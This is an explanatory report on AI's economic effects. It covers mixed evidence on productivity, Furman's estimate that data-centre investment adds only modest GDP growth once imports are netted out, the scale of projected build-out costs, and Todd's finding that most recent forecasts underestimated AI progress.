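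Researchers also get mixed results when they look for AI's effect across industries or companies. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, from the US agency that calculates GDP, found in its main model that AI raised productivity, but the result was less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. In March 2026, Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, but it did find gains of about 30% in particular uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*).

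### Growth from building data centres

Companies' spending on AI data centres can also raise GDP, even if AI makes no office worker more productive. The US is spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the computers in them. But Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026.

Imports explain the difference. Furman counts only spending above its earlier trend, and this excess had reached 1.3% of GDP. He assumes 75% of it goes to imported equipment, mostly computers. An imported computer adds to both US investment and US imports, which cancel out in GDP. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP in domestic production.

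Furman put this spending into the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy, which accounts for higher interest rates and their effect on other investment. He also added the rise in AI companies' share prices, which makes shareholders richer and leads them to spend more. Together, the two raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points in the model, though he stresses that this is only one model.

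These are gains in demand, and they would disappear if the boom ended. In Furman's model, a collapse in both data-centre spending and AI share prices would reduce growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the next, well short of a recession. Productivity gains would last longer, but his estimates exclude them. He thinks they are beginning to appear, though the signs are "debatable and not large".

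Investors must be expecting a gain much larger than 0.7% of GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the build-out will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year. Even with some customers abroad, a 0.7% gain could not justify spending on that scale. The investment pays off only if AI is used much more deeply outside software, or if new uses appear that these calculations leave out.

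### How earlier forecasts have done

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

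| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
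| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd was partly evaluating his own work, but he included his mistakes, and most of the forecasts can be checked against clear numbers. The errors were largest for mathematics and smaller for the use of AI at work. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. People can therefore badly underestimate AI's future abilities and still be about right on its economic effects over a year or two.

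Todd's figures weaken the lowest growth forecasts. Acemoglu assumed that firms would use AI profitably for 4.6% of tasks after ten years, but people were already using it for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025. Not all of that use saves money, and the two percentages don't weight tasks the same way. But if AI cut the cost of those tasks by as much as Acemoglu assumed, the productivity gain would be about 0.8%, more than he expected for the whole decade.
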